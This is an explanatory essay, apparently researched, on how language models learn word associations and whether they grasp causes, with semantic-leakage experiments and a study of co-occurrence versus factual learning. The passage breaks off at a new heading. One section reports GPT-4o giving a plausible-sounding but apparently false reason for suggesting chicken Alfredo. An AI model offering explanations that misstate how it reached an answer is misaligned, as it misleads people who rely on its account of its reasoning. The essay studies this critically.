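# How language models link associated ideas without grasping the reasons, and what this does to long stories

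## What next-word prediction teaches, and what makes a story hang together

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write letters, computer code and fiction. A model learns to predict by training on an enormous body of text, in which some words and ideas appear together far more often than others, such as doctors and hospitals, or school buses and the colour yellow. With enough of these links, a program can write a fluent paragraph about a doctor whether or not it has learned why doctors and hospitals go together. Knowing why matters more as a text gets longer, because readers expect the events of a story to happen for reasons.

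Experiments on whether language models grasp the reasons behind the links they make, most of them from 2024 to 2026, have had mixed results. In some, models link ideas that nothing in the text connects. In others, they track causes, or choose a word before writing the line that leads up to it. To understand why the results differ, a reader needs to know what the training task rewards and what a story has besides words that fit together.

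### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "King" is probably a single token, while a rare surname may take several. For any stretch of text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the arithmetic in *Large Language Models* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model first gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

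In training, the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty for each prediction, which engineers call the loss, is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

If the next token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.8 (with natural logarithms). If it is "that", the loss is about 2.5. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and rises to 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand. Training averages the loss over many tokens, adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to lower that average, and repeats this over vast amounts of text.

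To write, the program needs a rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. It could always take the likeliest one, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that this produces generic and often repetitive text. It could instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44 times in 100. Each odd word is then very unlikely, but there are so many of them that the program will draw one fairly often. If unsuitable words held 1 per cent of the probability at every step, to use an invented figure, a story of 10,000 tokens would contain about a hundred of them.

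The usual compromise is a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. The ranking of the words stays the same at every temperature, but the program picks lower-ranked words more often as the temperature rises.

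During training, a language model predicts each word from the original text before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. When it writes a long story, it continues from its own output, so a mistake on the first page becomes part of the text it uses to write the tenth.

The chatbots people use have gone through further training. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model with the same next-word prediction loss on examples of requests and good responses. They then use people's choices between pairs of answers to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Either stage may change how a model handles a story, but most of what it has stored about the world comes from its initial training on next-word prediction.

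### Measuring what goes with what

That first stage can teach a surprising range of things. Jurafsky and Martin give a few sentences with the last word missing. A model that learns to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" learns that these are flowers. Other sentences teach it the square root of 4, or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But repeated exposure to "The professor said that he" may also teach it to expect a man whenever a professor speaks, and the loss rewards that expectation in the same way as the facts.

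Linguists were measuring such links long before there were large models. In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The measure now goes by the name of pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ].

P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of meeting each word, and P(x, y) is the probability of meeting both. The product in the denominator is what P(x, y) would be if the two words occurred independently.

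In an invented set of 1,000,000 passages, 10,000 contain "yellow", 1,000 contain "school bus" and 400 contain both. If the two terms were unrelated, about 1% of the school-bus passages, or 10, would contain "yellow". The actual number is 40 times as high, and the base-2 logarithm of 40 gives a PMI of 5.32. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative value would mean that the terms appear together less often than expected by chance.

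PMI is directly related to the training loss. Suppose a model has to predict whether a passage contains "yellow". The best estimate is 1 per cent with no other information, and 40 per cent if the passage mentions a school bus. On a passage with both, using the second estimate instead of the first cuts the loss from 6.64 to 1.32 bits (the unit for logarithms to base 2), and the difference, 5.32, is exactly the PMI. On school-bus passages without "yellow", the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.74. But the average over all 1,000 school-bus passages falls from 2.67 to 0.97, so training pushes the model strongly towards the association.

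Church and Hanks searched news text for pairs of words that appeared within five words of each other. They found "set" followed by "off" more than 64 times as often as chance predicts. Pairs also tended to favor one order. In 44 million words from 1988, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times, while "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times. They attributed such imbalances to biases "ranging from sexism to syntax". They ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer because their measure becomes unstable when counts are small.

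The formula doesn't record why a pair goes together. Fire and smoke go together because one causes the other, and umbrellas and puddles because rain leads to both. Yellow goes with school buses, and bread with butter, by convention. A surname may go with a town only because one widely copied news item put them in the same headline. The training loss includes the probability of the token that came next, but it has no term for the reason either. One possible symptom is semantic leakage, in which an unrelated word in the prompt shifts the output towards its own meaning.

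A model trained to predict the next word can learn more than associations, because learning the real reason behind an association can also lower its loss. Take a passage in which a woman opens an umbrella against the August sun and looks down at the pavement. A model that has learned only the link from umbrellas to puddles will give "wet" too much probability, and its loss will be high when the next word is "hot". A model that has learned that rain makes pavement wet will predict better.

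How strongly next-word prediction pushes a model to learn the reason behind an association depends on how often the two lead to different predictions in the training text, and on whether a set of narrower associations (umbrella with sun, umbrella with beach) would predict nearly as well. The training task alone does not determine which of these a given model learns, so only testing the model can show it.

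### Two ways of ending up in hospital

Psychologists faced the same problem with human readers, because related words and causal links tend to occur together in ordinary stories. Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen (2005) separated them with two-sentence stories in *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation*. One story ends with Malcolm being carried unconscious to a hospital. It opens in one version with him working as a doctor in family practice, and in another with a stray baseball hitting him in the head.

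To measure association, they used latent semantic analysis, a program that scores passages as similar when their words occur in similar contexts. The doctor sentence scored 0.35 for similarity to the hospital sentence, and the baseball sentence scored 0.07. But the baseball sentence better explains why Malcolm went to hospital. Across all their stories, readers rated how well sentences answered such "why" questions, giving the causally close sentences an average of 4.84 out of 6 and the causally distant ones 2.53.

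Causal links affected both how fast people read the final sentence and how well they remembered it. Associative links also helped memory, but they affected reading time only under narrower conditions. People use both kinds of link, so a model's sensitivity to association doesn't by itself show that it is insensitive to cause. Cases like Malcolm's, where association and cause conflict, are more informative.

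### Story, plot and the test of a cause

The novelist E. M. Forster drew a similar distinction for whole books. In *Aspects of the Novel* (1927), he defined a story as a series of events in order of time, such as "The king died and then the queen died". A plot emphasizes causality, as in "The king died, and then the queen died of grief". Readers of a plot ask "why?", rather than the "and then?" of someone listening to a story. Forster added that a plot demands memory, because a reader who has forgotten the king by the time the queen dies will not be able to work out why she died.

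In 1985, the psychologists Trabasso and van den Broek supplied a test that lets someone apply Forster's distinction sentence by sentence. Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, set out its three conditions. The cause must not come after the effect. It must still be in force when the effect occurs, as a goal is while someone pursues it. It must also be necessary, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. Student readers in a 1989 study rated causal links as strongest when all three conditions held, which suggests that the test reflects how people already judge causes.

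Here is a four-sentence story, made up for the purpose:

> Ruth locked her brother's bicycle in the shed. On the jetty she dropped the only key into the lake. A heron landed beside her. The next morning her brother walked to work.

"And then" fits between any two of these sentences, so on the surface they form what Forster calls a story. They also form a plot, since a reader can tell from them why the brother walked, even though the word "because" never appears.

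By the counterfactual test, Ruth's brother would have ridden to work if she had left the shed open, and he could have opened the door if she had kept the key. Locking the shed and parting with the key were therefore both necessary for the walk, but neither was enough by itself. He would have walked even if the heron had stayed away. Researchers call an event like the heron's landing, which leads to nothing, a dead end. Association alone would still be enough to put a heron in the story, because herons go with lakes and jetties.

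The test has weaknesses. It relies on the reader's assumptions, such as that the brother normally cycles and has no second bicycle. It also fails when an event has two causes that would each have been enough. If the bicycle also had two flat tyres, he would have walked even with the shed open, and the test would wrongly rule Ruth out as a cause.

A further difficulty, which matters more for fiction, is that one event can be necessary for another without being the reason for it. *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000) uses the example of Jimmy, who walks through a doorway and slams the door behind him. He could not have slammed it behind him without going through, so the link passes the test of necessity. But going through only makes the slam possible and does not explain it. Saying that Jimmy was fed up with waiting would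 answer Forster's "why?"

The same researchers measured how often people use causal links when writing a story. Thirty students read a story of 37 sentences and at 16 points wrote what happened next. Of the 480 continuations, 86 per cent had a causal link to the sentence just before. Nearly all of those were consequences of it, and for more than half of these consequences the earlier event was necessary but not sufficient, as with Jimmy's door. This gives a useful baseline for judging machines, since it shows that human writers usually, but not always, build on causes from one sentence to the next.

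### On topic, consistent, motivated

"Coherent" can mean several things, and a model may manage one and miss another. Toolan (2011), in *Coherence*, an entry in an online handbook of narrative theory, lists temporal, causal and thematic coherence alongside keeping to a topic and developing it, and notes that self-contradiction can stop a reader from building up the world of the story. For judging what models write, it helps to keep three properties apart:

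- **Staying on topic:** the sentences concern the same people, places and matters.
- **Consistency:** no statement contradicts another.
- **Motivated events:** what happens does so because of something the story has established, such as a cause or a character's aim.

A story can have the first two without the third:

> Paul opened his bakery at six. By nine he had sold all the rye bread. At noon he gave the shop to a customer and moved to Norway.

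Every sentence is about Paul and his bakery, and no two of them contradict each other. But nothing earlier in the story explains the gift or the move to Norway. One earlier sentence about a daughter in Bergen who had begged him to come would supply a reason for the move. The story could also explain his departure and still contradict itself, for example if Paul had that daughter but sold a rye loaf at ten after selling the last one by nine.

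Consistency and motivation are both harder to maintain in a longer story. A story of 10,000 words has perhaps 700 sentences, which makes about 245,000 pairs that could contradict each other. Motivation depends on fewer links, but the linked events may be many pages apart. A writer may also withhold a reason, so a judge who expects every event to be explained immediately would mark down every mystery. In Forster's example, nobody can explain a queen's death until they discover that she died of grief.

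Not every sentence needs a cause. Aristotle wanted plots in which removing any incident would dislocate the whole, but Toolan considers that standard neither usual nor even optimal, and expectations vary with genre and culture. Forster himself complained that Thomas Hardy relied so heavily on causality that his characters became "dry and thin". The heron can stay unexplained, but a missing reason does more damage when the event changes somebody's life, as Paul's does.

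Programmers wrote characters' motives into some early story programs by hand. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, describe one such program, TALE-SPIN (1977), whose characters followed plans to satisfy goals such as hunger or friendship. Nobody writes motives into a language model, so any ability to track them has to come from training. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring individual features of a narrative separately rather than giving it a single score for quality. That seems right, since smooth, on-topic prose could earn a high overall score even when a character's reason for acting is missing.

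### What counts as grasping a connection

From here on, a system "grasps" a connection to the extent that it can use the connection correctly under negation, in reverse, in combination with other facts and in changed circumstances. Experiments can check this, though philosophers dispute whether it amounts to understanding. Ruth's story can illustrate all four uses.

With negation, Ruth does not lock the shed, and the brother should ride. Reversal means reasoning from effect to cause. If he did ride, somebody must have found the key or forced the door. Plain facts can be reversed too, so anyone who knows that Ruth is Ben's sister should be able to name Ben's sister. Combination adds another fact to the story. If a neighbour has a bicycle he may borrow, he need not walk even though the key is lost. With changed circumstances, the shed might have a lock that opens with a code he knows, and then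 the lost key makes no difference. Each variant keeps most of the original words, so a system that relied on what usually goes with locked sheds and lost keys would tend to keep predicting that he walks.

People face the same demand when they imagine how events could have gone differently. According to *Children’s counterfactual reasoning about causally overdetermined events*, a reasoner starts from a representation of reality, changes something in it and works out what the change would cause.

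The definition allows for degrees. A model may handle negation but fail when a relation is reversed, or follow a story for four sentences but lose track of it over forty pages. A single result can also mislead. A model may answer wrongly because the question was confusing, or correctly from memory because the story or something close to it was in the training text. The better experiments use new material and change one thing at a time.

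## An unrelated word in the prompt shapes the answer

In 2024, OpenAI's model GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". "Yellow" and "school bus" have the kind of association that PMI measures, but liking yellow is no reason to think a man drives a bus. Given a man who liked ants, GPT-4o named ant-covered chocolate as his favourite food. For a doctor's favourite song, it gave "Stayin' Alive" by the Bee Gees.

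Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) published these examples in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and named the pattern semantic leakage. They define it as an undue influence of a prompt word's meaning on the output, where "undue" means the two are more closely related than one would expect in natural text. They were the first to describe it in language models, though other researchers had reported something similar in image generators two years earlier. One of those generators, when asked for a zebra and a street, drew the zebra next to a zebra crossing.

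### Measuring a leak

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, around concepts such as colours, foods, animals, songs and jobs. Each has a control prompt that leaves out the concept. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the control is "His favorite food is". Longer prompts have longer controls. For example, a prompt about a field trip to the zoo has a control about a field trip.

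They gave the prompts to 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5) and ran each prompt ten times where they could.

A separate program then compares both completions with the concept. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each pair of completions receives a score:

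- 1 if the test completion is closer to the concept than the control completion is,
- 0 if it is further away,
- 0.5 if the two are equally close.

The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, as a percentage. For example, GPT-4o completed the koala prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". Suppose it completed the control with "pizza", and the similarity to "koalas" is 0.52 for "eucalyptus leaves" and 0.14 for "pizza" (the "pizza" completion and both figures are invented). The pair scores 1 because the first similarity is higher. If ten runs of this pair produced eight scores of 1, one of 0 and one tie, which counts as 0.5, the Leak-Rate would be (8 + 0 + 0.5) / 10, or 85 per cent.

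A model with no leakage should score about 50 per cent. If mentioning koalas made no difference, both prompts would produce the same range of favourite foods, and the test completion would be closer to koalas just as often as the control completion.

A Leak-Rate of 75 per cent therefore suggests that about half of the completions leaked, not three quarters. Suppose that a share *q* of the pairs leak and always score 1, while the rest average 0.5. The Leak-Rate is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is 75 per cent when *q* is one half. This is only a rough conversion, because a completion that leaks may still lose the comparison. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so 0.31 against 0.30 counts as much as 0.52 against 0.14.

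### Leakage in 13 models

All 13 models scored above 50 per cent on each of the three similarity measures Gonen and colleagues used. Scores ranged from 66.8 to 78.1 with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, and from 61.2 to 71.7 with SentenceBERT, which compares whole sentences. With OpenAI's embeddings, they ranged from 72.8 to 85.5. GPT-4o scored 76.9, 70.4 and 85.0 respectively.

The choice of measure moved GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points, so it was important to check the results against human judgment. Two annotators judged 109 pairs of completions from GPT-4o and another 109 from the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3. Their judgments gave Leak-Rates of 71.8 and 66.7, towards the lower end of the automatic results or below them. The annotators agreed well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39),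 so the automatic averages are more trustworthy than the score for any single completion.

Meta had released each Llama model in a base version, without instruction tuning, and in an instruction-tuned version, which leaked more. These are the Leak-Rates with BERTScore, where "7B" means 7 billion weights:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
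| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

The difference was statistically significant except for Llama 2 13B, and the other two similarity measures showed differences in the same direction. Gonen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that instruction tuning rewards specific answers. "School bus driver" sounds more informative than "teacher," which would suit almost anybody. Alternatively, tuning may make a model more responsive to everything in a prompt, including the parts that don't matter.

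In most of the Llama models, leakage was highest at temperature 0, when the program always takes the most likely token. The GPT models showed no clear trend. The Llama result suggests that the leaking word is often the most probable one, and usually not an improbable word let in by a higher temperature. More randomness makes the leaking word appear less often.

A leak can also make an associated word more likely without making it the most likely. In *Semantic leakage*, the data scientist Thomas Wood could not get either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to answer "bus driver", but he could see the five most likely next tokens in one version of GPT-3.5. After "He likes green. He works as a", they included "gard" at 7.2 per cent and "landsc" at 3.0 per cent, presumably the start of "gardener" and "landscaper". Neither was in the top five when the colour was yellow or blue. The most likely token was "software"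 for green and "graphic" for the other two colours, so someone who saw only the most likely answer could have missed the link between green and gardening.

### Cold feet and a hurt ankle

Idioms make the leak easier to see, because the literal meaning of their words can shape the answer even when the sentence doesn't use it. In one prompt, a woman got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, then stayed at home the next day with an injury. GPT-4o placed the injury in her ankle. In another, a man received the green light for a project and later sent out invitations. GPT-3.5 put them in bright green envelopes "to match the theme of the project".

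In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, takes semantic leakage as evidence that they learn correlations between words rather than concepts. He points out that doctors probably like the Bee Gees no more than other people do. ("Stayin' Alive" has a medical connection, since instructors use its beat to teach chest compressions, but that is little reason to expect doctors to prefer it.) The idioms support his reading, because the word "feet" had an effect that the meaning of the phrase can't explain.

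Results from other languages fit this explanation less well. Gonen and colleagues translated their prompts into Hebrew and Chinese, and also made mixed versions that began in one of those languages and ended in English. After a Hebrew or Chinese sentence about koalas, GPT-4o still completed the English one with "eucalyptus leaves". Human annotators found Leak-Rates between 70.6 and 78.4 in the four settings, much as in English. The Hebrew word for a koala seldom appears next to the English word "eucalyptus", so the link probably depends on something the languages share, closer to a concept than to a word. The model is still wrong to use this link, because a man who likes koalas has no reason to eat what they eat.

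### A child called Coral

Gonen and colleagues tested how leakage affects longer texts by asking GPT-4o for short stories about a child and changing only the child's name. They used 23 names that are, or resemble, ordinary words.

Coral's story is set in a coastal town called Seaview. She explores the shore, collects shells in her basket, and meets friendly crabs and playful dolphins. By the end, the town knows her as the child who brought it the ocean's magic. Melody's story is set in Harmonyville, where she lives in a home filled with music and plays the violin. She follows a sorrowful tune to a bird and cheers it up by playing for it.

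Before measuring the leakage, the researchers deleted the child's name wherever it occurred, even where "coral" meant the animal. The Leak-Rates were 78.7 with BERTScore, 60.9 with SentenceBERT and 76.1 with OpenAI's embeddings. The BERTScore rate is close to GPT-4o's rate for single sentences on the same measure, while the other two are each roughly nine points below their single-sentence equivalents.

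The name affects the text, since the sea disappears when the prompt has "Melody" instead. But it isn't a cause within the story. Children don't live by the sea because of what they are called, and the passages that Gonen and colleagues quote don't connect the two. A writer could connect them in a sentence, for instance by having her parents run a diving school and name her after the reef where they met. Without such a link, the town, the basket and the dolphins appear because of the name, for no reason that the characters could give.

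GPT-4o sometimes gave a reason for its answer, but not a good one. Asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. For a white pan it suggested chicken Alfredo, which has a white sauce, and explained that white pans are often non-stick and ideal for creamy dishes. It also suggested peppers and tomatoes more often for a red pan, asparagus for a green one and lemon for a yellow one, so the white pan's colour is much more likely than its coating to have prompted the Alfredo. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

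### Stories by models of 2026

Newer models still take the themes of their stories from a stray word in the prompt. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a single word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", in a prompt for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The same model then read two stories and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. When the prompt introduced the word only with "Your word is", four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2) identified the story in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent.

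Holtzman and West treat this condition as equivalent to semantic leakage. That seems too generous, because a person who heard "Your word is violin" and then had to write a story might well take the violin as the assignment. Their main experiment is better evidence, because its prompt called the word a secret and told the model not to mention it or hint at it. None of the stories contained the word, yet the reader matched word and story in 79 per cent of trials for Llama 4, 78 for Opus and DeepSeek, and 71 for Sonnet. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and its bow.

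GPT-5.4 differed in that the instruction removed most of the signal, cutting its score from 99 per cent to 42 per cent. A stronger instruction, to avoid every association with the word, led most of the models to write about something conspicuously remote from it. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate against the wall and drives off at over ninety. These figures come from 420 comparisons per model, but the comparisons reuse stories about only 15 words, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

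The short jokes showed no trace of the unrelated word in the prompt. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus told the same joke, about atoms making up everything. Generated stories also reuse stock material, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found a lighthouse in about half of almost 20,000 of them. But a story leaves the model more choices than a one-line joke does. It needs a setting, a hero and an occupation, and when several options are about equally likely, a word in the prompt can determine which one the model picks.

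Some irrelevant details have little effect on some recent models. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), the prompts began with examples containing irrelevant numbers, some with sinister associations, then asked for dinner party guests. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same kinds of guest whatever the numbers were. Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most clearly, while Opus 4.6's shifted slightly towards authoritarian and morally complex figures.

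### Smaller models, and somebody else's koalas

Larger models do not necessarily leak less. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 and found that the smallest leaked least. On the original 109 prompts, the BERTScore Leak-Rate was 69.3 for the model with half a billion weights, 75.2 at 1.5 billion, 83.0 at 3 billion and 74.8 at 7 billion. The smallest model also leaked least on a new set of 720 prompts about colours. The peak at 3 billion came largely from that model repeating the prompt, as when it put tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing.

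The smallest model scored low because the first sentence had no effect on its completions. Whether that sentence described a house painted black, green, brown or orange, the model completed "She saw a" with "tree in the yard" every time. Leakage also rose with model size in Holtzman and West's secret-word test, where Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights leaked nothing measurable and one with 70 billion reached 84 per cent. A low Leak-Rate may therefore mean that a model separates relevant from irrelevant details, or that it hardly uses the details at all.

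A larger model might leak because it infers what sort of person the prompt describes. Somebody who likes yellow might enjoy a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* by giving the preference to one person and asking about another. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions. The crucial version is "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", because Henry's preference is no evidence about Michael.

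All nine models still scored well above 50 per cent, and four of them leaked more when the koalas belonged to somebody else. For these models, at least, leakage doesn't depend on forming an impression of one person. They also failed a very simple test of using a connection correctly in changed circumstances, since moving the koalas from Michael to Henry should have removed their influence on Michael's dinner. The nine were base and instruction-tuned versions of two small Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was new when the study appeared in October 2026.

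Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with stereotypes. The models called a person female in 34.8 per cent of answers when the prompt said the person walked past a cosmetics store or came across another concept associated with women, compared with 14.2 per cent when the sentence was neutral. Across all the concepts, male and female, being near something had 73 per cent of the effect of taking part in it.

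Their experiment leaves another explanation open. Writers usually mention a detail because it is going to matter, so text that mentions koalas is more likely than other text to mention them again, and the training loss rewards a model for expecting this. An answer Wood got from GPT-4o fits this explanation. When he described a patient with a fever and a headache whose favourite colour was yellow, the model wrote that the colour "could be a subtle hint towards jaundice". A model that tends to treat every detail as a clue would also connect Henry's koalas with Michael's dinner. A two-sentence prompt encourages this more than most texts do, because it contains no other clues. Chen and colleagues kept their prompts short to isolate the effect of one concept, and they leave long contexts to future work.

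### When an echo is a mistake

Stray associations affect people too. In what psychologists call semantic priming, someone who has just read "doctor" recognises "nurse" more quickly. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models were at least as susceptible to such priming as people. The paper's own experiments, on base models, show that models also tend to repeat the grammatical structure of an earlier sentence. After a sentence in which someone "gave a toy to a man", the models were more likely to complete "The student sent the" with a thing followed by "to" and a person. The effect was stronger when the second sentence was about the same man.

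But recognising a word faster doesn't mean a person would write it down. Someone may think of eucalyptus after reading about koalas and then reject it as an answer. In *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, Beeker contrasts the models with people, who generally know better than to infer a job from a colour, and quotes Blevins's view that much of what next-word prediction teaches is "very surface level". The contrast is plausible, but some people would surely write "school bus driver" for fun if asked to fill in the job of a man who likes yellow. Gonen and colleagues left the comparison with human priming for later, and without completions by people it is hard to say how large the difference is.

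Novelists deliberately match names to characters and settings. Dickens called a brutal schoolmaster Wackford Squeers, and a children's author with a heroine named Coral might put her by the sea. Smilga argues that leakage can make a text more coherent and its vocabulary richer, and her smallest model, which put a tree in every yard, is evidence for this. In a story, though, such echoes mainly keep the text on topic and don't give characters reasons to act. Dickens could also have chosen to avoid the echo and call the man Smith, but Opus 4.6 lacked that control in the secret-word test, where its stories were as easy to match with the word when it was told to hide it as when it wasn't.

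The Leak-Rate measures relatedness rather than error, so it can't distinguish a reasonable echo from a mistaken one. In Smilga's example, somebody paints a house green. If the next sentence mentions a "green house", the model has only referred back to that house, but the pair counts as a leak. In an example from Gonen and colleagues' own list, a man watches a flamenco concert and Llama 3 8B gives him paella for dinner. Many flamenco concerts take place in Spain, so paella is more likely after one, and a perfect predictor would score above 50 per cent on that prompt.

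Their definition requires a link stronger than natural text would contain, but they compare the output with a control prompt instead of natural text. A high Leak-Rate therefore shows only that the extra word changed the answer. Whether it changed the answer too much depends on facts about koalas, concerts and jobs, so a reader has to judge each case. Some cases are easy to judge, as when Llama 2 7B's chat version followed "John likes tigers" by writing that John's father was working "as a tiger in a zoo".

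## Learning that two names go together without learning the fact

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested what a language model learns from a sentence such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". They invented 20 countries and their capitals for the experiment, so no model could have read about them before. One was Andoria, whose capital, Copperton, is famous for its lion. Research on semantic leakage looks at how an association influences what a model writes, whereas this experiment looks at how a model comes to store one.

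The method was fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a small amount of new text. The models were Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 7B.

### Two ways to learn about Andoria

There were 40 facts, half about capitals and half about animals. Some copies of the models read plain statements, with each fact in ten wordings. Other copies read passages that gave the same facts indirectly. Slightly simplified, one of these might run:

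> Northbridge is red. Salton is blue. Copperton is green. Clearview is yellow. The capital city of Andoria is green.

The colours and the three other cities change from passage to passage. The rest of the indirect passages are multiple-choice questions, each followed by the letter of the right answer.

In the passage above, "Andoria" appears with "Salton" as often as with "Copperton", so co-occurrence within a single passage doesn't single out the capital. Across all the Andoria passages it does, because Copperton is always one of the four cities, while any given rival appears in about one passage in six.

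The more important difference is what the model has to predict. After "The capital city of Andoria is", the next word in the plain text is "Copperton", which the model can predict from the pairing of the two names alone. The last word of the indirect passage is "green". To predict that, the model has to get from Andoria to Copperton and then from Copperton to its colour.

### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

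Zhang, Li and Wu used two ratios to tell a learned pairing from a learned fact. With P(word | text) for the probability the model gives to a word after a text, they are

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(Northbridge | The capital city of Andoria is)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is) / P(Copperton | The capital city of Andoria is not).

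Here are two models with made-up probabilities:

| | "Copperton" after "is" | "Northbridge" after "is" | "Copperton" after "is not" | Comparison ratio | Negation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 900 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 30 | 30 |

Model A looks better informed than it is. It gives the right answer a higher probability than Model B does, and gives Northbridge very little, but it also completes "The capital city of Andoria is not" with "Copperton" 88 times in 100, which is false. It has learned that "Copperton" comes after "Andoria" and "capital", and the word "not" makes almost no difference. Model B gives the right answer a lower probability, but its completions change when "not" is added, as would those of anyone who knew the fact.

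After training on plain text, the real models resembled Model A. Across the three models, the logarithm of the comparison ratio ranged from 13.6 to 22.1, and the logarithm of the negation ratio was at most 0.003. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the right city at least 800,000 times the probability of a rival city, and almost the same probability with "not" as without it. After training on indirect text, the comparison ratios were much lower, between about 8 and 670, but the negation ratios rose to between 5 and 30.

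A negation ratio near 1 is strong evidence that a model has learned only the pairing. A high ratio is weaker evidence that it has learned the fact, because words like "a" or "known" often follow "is not", which lowers the probability of every city name. Comparing Copperton's negation ratio with Northbridge's would have been a stricter test.

### Using the facts

The researchers then asked questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. These are the percentages that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

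| Type of question | Example | Plain text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison | Which runs faster, Brightwater's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

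After training on plain text, the model could name the city for Andoria and the animal for Copperton, yet it failed more than six times in ten on two-step questions that required combining such answers. Still, guessing among 20 animals would give only 5 per cent, so plain text had taught it something it could use. On the comparison questions, guessing gives about 50 per cent, so 65.0 is a poor score and 84.0 is less impressive than it looks.

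Multiple choice is the least reliable row. Two of the three kinds of indirect passage were themselves multiple-choice questions, and according to an appendix to the study, a model trained on that format will get nearly all such questions right whatever it has learned. The two-step row is better evidence, but it has a similar weakness. Going from Andoria to Copperton to "green" is good practice for going from Andoria to Copperton to "lion", so the indirect text may have taught the models how to chain links in general as well as the specific links they needed.

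The other two models showed much the same pattern. On two-step questions, Llama 3 70B scored 35.0 after plain text and 91.2 after indirect text, and Gemma scored 36.2 and 81.2. After plain text, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on every type of question except the simple one, where both scored 100. But the researchers trained the 70B model by adjusting a small add-on rather than all the weights, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

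The advantage of indirect text was smaller with real facts. Zhang, Li and Wu took facts recently added to Wikipedia and asked questions that required several of them. Llama 3 8B scored 27.4 before any fine-tuning, 61.3 after fine-tuning on plain text and 74.6 after fine-tuning on indirect text. The 70B model scored 49.7, 77.9 and 85.7. The gap between indirect and plain text was 13 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger, compared with 54 in an invented world. The models had already learned a good deal about the real people and places in the questions.

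### Resetting the layers

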